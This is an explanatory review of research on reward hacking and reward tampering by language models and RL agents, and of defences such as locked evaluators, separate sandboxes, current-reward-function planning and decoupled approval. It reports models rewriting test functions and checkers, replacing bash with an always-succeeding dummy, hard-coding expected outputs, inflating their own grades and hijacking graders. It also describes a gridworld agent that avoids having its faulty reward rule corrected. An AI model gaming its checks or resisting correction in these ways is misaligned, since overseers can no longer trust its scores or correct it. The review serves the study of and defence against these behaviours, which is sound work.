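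More information about the scorer didn't always lead to more tampering. When the prompt added that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any of them fails, the trained model hacked only about 21 percent of the time. The fuller description may have made the function's purpose clearer, but the researchers ran each variation only once, so the lower rate could also be due to chance. When the prompt stated outright that defining the function would overwrite the real one, the model still learned to overwrite it.

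*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on a simpler task, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives two files and can rewrite both. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other checks the answer. The researchers had untouched copies of the puzzles, so they could tell exactly when a passing answer was false.

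Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle. All eight could read the checker and had permission to change it, so knowing the rule and being able to change it were not enough to make a model cheat.

The researchers then trained the six honest models on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written these solutions, occasionally cheating without being asked when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The researchers kept every solution that passed the checker, as developers commonly do, which left about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, or 1.2 percent. Most of the larger models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated more than 96 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did not take up cheating. When the researchers removed the cheats from Qwen2.5-7B's examples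 and repeated the training, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence that a few demonstrations can cause tampering that would not otherwise develop. They may also have influenced the form it took. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat unaided, always tampered with the data, changing the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the demonstrations, almost always tampered with the rule instead, rewriting the checker to return "true". The models also differ in size, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole difference.

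Training on tampering also made an input exploit more common. Khalifa and colleagues later tested Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated by copying expected answers from those tests into the code had risen from 3 to 38 percent.

*From Rebound to Remedy* traces the discovery in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which had permission to rewrite the test function. Many of their answers rewrote it from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models mostly stopped rewriting the function and tried to solve the problems. After about 25, they began rewriting it again, this time with print statements that could not fail. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9 percent of the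 time and Llama 78.9 percent.

A model trying to rig a test would be unlikely to write one that its own code fails. The early rewrites look more like the common programmers' habit of adding a few tests after a solution. If so, the first tampering here came from a habit that happened to affect the scorer, as a small change to a file name could in the sorting search, rather than from a plan based on how the scorer works. Training then kept the versions that earned higher scores.

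Measurements of the two models' internal activity fit this reading. The researchers identified patterns of activity associated with taking shortcuts, deceiving, and knowing that an evaluator will check the work. The shortcut pattern distinguished hacked answers from others almost perfectly. The evaluator pattern rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found a closer link between modelling an evaluator and hacking. The results may differ because this experiment derived its evaluator pattern from general sentences about being tested, so the pattern could miss specific knowledge of a test function.

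GPT-OSS 120b had failed to learn the three exploits even after reading documents about them. Yudelson and Ivanov then trained it without any documents on a more varied set of coding environments, ordered to encourage exploration, and it found many other exploits. In one environment, where they had made many of the tests impossible to overwrite, the model learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success. They had thought it would have to reason about each case. Kimi K2.5, under similar training, most often hard-coded the expected outputs, which is an input exploit.

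Models don't always discover exploits unaided, though. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. This was despite hints in the problem descriptions from which a model could in principle have worked out the exploits.

### Does understanding reward lead a model to pursue it?

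Alex Turner's 2022 essay describes an agent that declines to press its own reward button. The example is based on the view that reward arrives after the agent has acted and strengthens whatever computations led to the action. A model rewarded for repairing code becomes more likely to repeat what it did while repairing the code. This can happen without the model coming to want reward, just as people come to value their friends without knowing about the brain's reward system.

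As reports of reward hacking by language models multiplied, readers asked Turner whether they refuted the essay. He replied that the term covers two different things. One is specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. The other is reward optimization, where it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. According to Turner, nearly everything observed so far was specification gaming. He counted Denison and colleagues' result in his favour, because a model that training had nudged towards editing its reward almost never did so. (He gives the count as 8 in about 33,000 trials, lower than the 45 that Anthropic reports.)

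Turner's distinction is about motive, so it is independent of the one between input exploits and tampering. A model could choose its words purely because they will get the highest rating, which is reward optimization through an input exploit. Phi-4-mini could overwrite a test function because it has a habit of writing tests, which is tampering that isn't motivated by reward. A model's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of its motive either. Turner notes that a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a stereotype about AI from its training text.

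Turner also withdrew part of his original argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent sought it early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. But language models have already read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, because models can have thoughts about pursuing reward from the start and training can strengthen those thoughts. He still predicts that reward optimization will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

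OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested something close to this in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. A model trying to please its grader and one trying to help its user behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, so the researchers used invented documents to make what the grader rewards conflict with what someone else wants.

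They made two copies of a model. The first read documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second read the reverse. If f is the use of comprehensions, G the grader and D the developer, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D opposes it − rate of f when G opposes f and D prefers it.

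For example, if the first copy used comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Each copy has read about both preferences, so the measure controls for the documents merely bringing comprehensions to mind.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader generally widened during training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities against one another, such as users against developers. The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, a model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on what the documents had said the grader rewards, while an early version was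 much less sensitive to this.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model act more on what it believes about its scorer. They don't refute Turner's claim about motive, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks the grader's approval only as a means to something else. Reward-seeking is also different from tampering. A model that writes comprehensions to please a grader doesn't change how it is scored, and one that skips every difficult test from habit may have no beliefs about a grader. Still, the two seem to occur together. When Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained GPT-OSS 120b to hack, its average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points, although the gap of a Kimi K2.5 model with similar training changed far less.

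In a later Anthropic paper, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were hackable. The model would tamper with its reward function, and in a simulated cybersecurity test it tried to hijack the grader. Its reasoning was strongly focused on satisfying the grader or scoring highly. In tests with no clear grader, it behaved as its developers wanted.

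This is the most serious evidence so far against Turner's prediction, although he set a demanding standard for disproving it. The system would have to choose higher reward over a completed task more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and do so by interfering with the reward signal. Willingness to tamper in some tests falls short of that. The motive may matter less than the behaviour if the practical question is whether a trained model will use what it knows about its scorer. Here, the behaviour came from training on environments that developers use in practice.

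### How a rare attempt becomes a habit

Across these experiments, knowledge contributes mainly by making it more likely that a first tampering attempt appears among the outputs that training samples. Reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only what the model has actually produced. Several of the experiments used a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives answer i the weight

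Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If all the answers fail and get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose a group has 16 answers, and a failed answer earns 0.5 for correct formatting while a passing one earns 3.5. If 15 honest answers fail and one answer passes by replacing the test function, the tampering answer gets a weight of about 3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26, so a single success has a large effect. If eight of the honest answers also pass, each passing answer, including the tampering one, gets only about 0.9.

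This explains why difficult problems encourage tampering. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports that on easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, although the weaker Llama model did go back. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to tampering sooner.

Small differences in the starting rate also matter. Qwen3-4B produced 256 answers per training step, so at 0.09 percent it would make its first attempt after about four steps on average. The table applies the same batch size to the other rates, assuming each rate stays fixed until the first attempt. Only rows for the same task are comparable.

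| Task | Model | Outputs that attempt tampering | Average steps to the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable reward code | Trained only to be helpful | below 0.003% | more than 130 |
| Editable reward code | After the curriculum | 0.14% | 3 |
| Flawed grading code | Documents portray Claude as honest | 0.01% | 39 |
| Flawed grading code | No documents | 0.02% | 20 |
| Flawed grading code | Documents portray Claude as a hacker | 0.09% | 4 |
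| Replaceable test function | Qwen3-4B before training | 0.09% | 4 |

The blind search needed 6.25 million trials to empty the answer file, which would take about 24,400 training steps of this size. Qwen3-4B trained for only 200. A rate of 0.09 percent amounts to about 46 attempts over those 200 steps, and training can reward any that work, even though the same rate looks negligible in a test of a finished model.

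The experiments that directly changed the starting rate fit this account. Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. The models given the 5 percent set were the slowest to start cheating under reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent with every set, so for that model the share of cheats affected only how soon cheating began. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, none of the models that had learned from documents started using the exploits until the researchers encouraged exploration, partly by sampling more answers to each problem.

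A model can also acquire the missing knowledge by exploring. Yudelson and Ivanov tested their models on a maze task that the models hadn't been trained on. The models seldom searched the file system for the code that calculated the reward, but the few times a model found the code, it exploited it successfully.

Feedback can have the same effect within a single conversation. McKee-Reid and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a task from Denison and colleagues' curriculum where altering a checklist hides unfinished work. The model never altered the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers showed it its low reward, asked it to reflect and let it try again, it altered the checklist in 2 percent of conversations. Extra tries alone can't account for this. With no cases in 10,000 attempts, the rate per attempt is probably no higher than about 0.03 percent, so ten independent tries would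 succeed at most about 0.3 percent of the time.

Reflection alone never led the model to edit its reward function. McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained it on its own highest-scoring attempts, task by task. In two of the three runs that used reflection to generate those attempts, the trained model occasionally edited its reward function when tested without reflection. This never happened in the three runs without reflection, but two of those ended early because the model produced too few successful cheats to train on.

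## Protecting the scorer and repairing the metric

The models that tampered in these experiments could all reach the code or data used to score them, so one remedy is to remove that access. The usual remedy for input exploits is to improve the metric. Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that a better reward model could in principle solve reward gaming, but they said that whether this would work in practice was one of the biggest open questions.

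Protecting the scorer and repairing the metric fix different problems. In the sorting search, a candidate can overwrite the results file however good the tests are, and the five-number sorter still scores 100 on a locked-down machine.

Stolen answers don't fit this division. Copying a stolen answer is an input exploit, but a stricter comparison won't catch it because the answer is correct. The engineer has to stop the agent from reading the answer file, so she has to control what the agent can read as well as what it can change.

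### Locking the evaluator

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested the two kinds of access separately. Its agents had to improve a machine-learning model on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) or judging whether a sentence expresses positive sentiment (SST-2). Each agent proposed edits to a folder that held the training script, the evaluation script and the data. It could tamper by editing the evaluation script, or make the model look better than it was by leaking test data into training.

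In the locked conditions, the researchers computed the score from a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the folder. A scripted attacker tried both routes in every run, while ordinary agents were told only to improve the metric.

| Condition | Routes that worked for the scripted attacker | Ordinary agents' runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | Tampering and leakage | 50% |
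| Evaluator locked | Leakage | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | Tampering | 50% |
| Both protections | Neither | 0% |

The ordinary agents tried to alter the evaluator in about half of their runs. Locking the evaluator necessarily reduced successful tampering to zero, because nothing the agents wrote in the folder could then affect the score. Locking also raised these agents' median running time by 25 to 31 percent. In control runs where the agent made no edits, both protections together added only about 2 percent.

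The 50 percent figure needs some caution. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The two language models were small, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so the figure could reflect one design editing the script nearly every time and the other hardly ever.

The agents didn't switch to leakage once the evaluator was locked, even where they could still read the test data. This is only weak evidence that locking doesn't shift cheating elsewhere, because the researchers didn't train the agents on the results, so the agents had little chance to learn that editing the script no longer worked. When Zhong and colleagues made test files read-only, some models still passed by using an object that compares as equal to anything.

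*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested several protections at once. They cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the share of tasks that agents completed hardly changed (83.2 percent before, 82.8 percent after). Stricter output checks and protected scoring files together reduced exploits by 41.5 percent, and restricting which files the agents could read reduced them by 36.9 percent. With the folder of precomputed answers gone, o3 searched the log and solved the task honestly.

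### Attackers who can read the scorer

An agent that can't change the scorer may still be able to study it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told strong models to get full marks on 102 command-line tasks without doing the work. They varied whether the scorer shared the agent's workspace and whether the agent could read the scorer's code. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

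| Set-up | Attacker can't read the scorer | Attacker can read the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Separate sandbox, after repeated repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the scorer to a separate sandbox more than halved the success rate of attackers who couldn't read its code, but hardly affected those who could. While the scorer was still in the shared workspace, a list of publicly known exploits raised Opus 5's success rate from 69.9 to 95.4 percent. After the move made the list out of date, attackers who had it succeeded 18.3 percent of the time, less often than attackers without it.

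These rates don't show how often agents cheat unasked, and they combine tampering with input exploits. The sandbox also had gaps. In one task, repairing the astronomy library Astropy, it accepted the agent's whole working folder, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then alternated between attacking the scorer and repairing it. Luna limited the submission to one file, but an attack then replaced a comparison function in the library NumPy with one that did nothing. Luna wrote a separate comparison function, and the next attack overwrote it during the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the known test cases, which is an input exploit, or quit before the tests finished.

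Protecting the scorer and improving its checks worked better together. With both, attackers who could read the code succeeded 63.1 percent of the time. When Zeng and colleagues kept the improved checks but left out the separate sandbox, the success rate was 92.8 percent. The rate was 91.2 percent when Luna had to look for flaws without reading the scorer, so knowledge of the scorer helps defenders too.

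Repairs can also make a metric worse by rejecting good work. Zeng and colleagues checked each repair against known honest solutions and had a model attempt the task from scratch. Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 93.1 to 91.2 percent with these and the other checks on repairs in place, and to 71.2 percent without them.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a similar process, in which blocking one exploit revealed others. The same problem arises when agents steal answers. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) blocked a route to protected material through the project history in a SWE-bench Pro task. The recorded exploit no longer worked, so the repair looked complete. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it.

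In another task, three models had downloaded a description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct, each from a different place. Luo and colleagues cut off network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine attempts passed, and it did so legitimately. They repaired only three tasks, but this one shows how much of a high score can depend on what an agent can read.

### Models that grade themselves

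A designer can't isolate the scorer from a model that grades its own answers. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence, under three conditions. In one, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1, and that grade was the reward. In another, the model graded its answers in the same way, but the reward came only from an outside check. In the third, the reward came from the outside check and the model did not grade itself.

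When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, it soon graded them at about 0.95, although their measured accuracy was about 0.05. Without self-grading, their accuracy reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when grades determined the reward and 0.55 when they didn't. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when they did and close to zero or negative when they didn't.

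The 0.55 may overstate the models' overconfidence. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words. The comparison between the two conditions is stronger evidence, because the models graded themselves the same way in both and only the source of the reward differed.

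A model can learn this kind of tampering by trial and error, without understanding how training works, because it only has to write a higher number and each increase brings more reward. Inflating grades didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral still got about 75 percent of the answers right while inflating its arithmetic grades.

Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models. For example, such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

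### Judging plans by the current rule

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They propose changing what the agent stands to gain. In their design, current-reward-function optimization, the agent judges its plans by the scoring rule in force when it makes them. If Θₖ is the rule at the time of planning, k, the agent adds up

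R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over all later times t. A future change to the rule then can't make a plan look better.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the faulty starting rule rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, so two rocks are worth 2 per time step, and two rocks and a diamond are worth 1. A standard agent changes the rule and receives 3 for two rocks and a diamond. An agent that judges its plans by the starting rule gains nothing by changing it, because the same arrangement is still worth 1.

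The starting rule is still wrong, though, and the agent may resist having it corrected. If the agent anticipates that a correction would make it collect the diamond later, it expects −1 per time step after the correction and 2 without it, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A second version of the design plans as if all its later actions would follow the present rule. This makes it indifferent to correction, so it makes no effort to avoid the user. In the example, the user corrects the rule and the agent collects the diamond. But an agent indifferent to changes in its rule also has no reason to protect the rule from accidents.

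Both versions need a rule that the agent can apply to imagined future states. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds that the reward must depend only on the state of the world, and that the rule must affect the world only through the agent's choices. If an agent could win other people's cooperation by visibly changing its rule, for example, it would again have a reason to change it. The argument that the version that resists correction has an incentive only to preserve its rule also assumes that the rule contains no information about how the world will develop.

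The design does nothing about input exploits, since an agent will still pursue whatever the current rule overrates. Preventing false data requires a separate solution.

### Decoupled feedback

Another approach lets the agent interfere with its feedback but designs the learning process so that the agent gains nothing by interfering. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated world for testing such designs. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's numerical feedback, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away.

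In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a design in this world that uses approval, meaning a supervisor rates an action with its long-term consequences already taken into account. At each step the agent picks one action to carry out and, independently, another to ask about. It learns only from the rating of the action it asked about.

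Suppose the supervisor rates collecting an apple 1 and pushing a block 0, but pushing the block adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it carries out, it receives 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to push the block. If it instead chooses the action it asks about and the action it carries out independently, picking each option half the time, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asked about. The apple then averages 6 and the block 5, so the agent learns to collect apples.

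In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number the supervisor had written. They used approval to train agents with Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, and with policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly.

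| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, penalised by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a true reward it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

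Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that considers only its next rating has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, and the approval agents tampered only when they came across blocks while doing the task. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. The last agent in the table gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent probably reflects accidental collisions.

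The detector caught all tampering by a separate standard agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. This agent had found an input exploit in the detector that let it keep tampering with the reward.

Decoupling relies on strong assumptions. The ratings must be accurate, and in this experiment they came from a network trained on the true rewards. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of any action the agent might ask about. An assistant that persuaded its user to approve of persuasion would break this condition by raising the rating of that action in particular. Uesato and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings, though they suspect that decoupling can still help when the condition doesn't fully hold. A human supervisor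 would also have to judge actions whose results nobody had seen.

### Access as a second cause

The remedies address different causes of undeserved scores, and none covers all of them.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the metric | Input exploits that the new checks catch | Tampering, and exploits nobody foresaw |
| Stop the agent from changing the scorer | Tampering by the blocked routes | Outputs that the scorer misjudges |
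| Stop the agent from reading the answers | Copying by the blocked routes | Weak checks, and tampering |
| Judge plans by the current rule | Gains from changing the rule | Faults in the rule, and false data |
| Decouple the feedback | Gains from shifting all ratings equally | Mistaken ratings, and tampering that favours one action |

The asymmetry claim explains tampering by what an optimizer knows, but the results of locking suggest that access is a second cause. Atinafu and Cohen's agents knew just as much when the evaluator was locked, but their edits no longer affected the score. Open files allowed GenProg's random edits to delete the target files, and Lenat had to put some of Eurisko's code out of its reach. The standard agent in Uesato and colleagues' experiment had no scoring code to read, but it learned by trial and error and tampered in 78 percent of episodes. The blocks were in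 the same room, and moving one a little further could raise the reward a little more.

Differences in access to the scorer could therefore explain part of the contrast between blind search and language-model agents. Most of the evolutionary searches that Lehman and colleagues collected had no apparent way to change the scorer, whereas coding agents often work in the folder that contains it. Kumar and colleagues note that simulated reinforcement-learning environments usually keep the reward separate from anything the agent can affect. A low rate of tampering in such experiments is weak evidence of what the same optimizers would do with more access.

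Knowledge still matters when a route to the scorer exists but is hard to find. The two causes also overlap, because an agent can learn how the scorer works by reading its code. Zeng and colleagues also ran their test on GPU programming tasks, with the scorer in a separate sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in cheating in 96.9 percent of attempts when it could read the scorer's code and in none when it couldn't.
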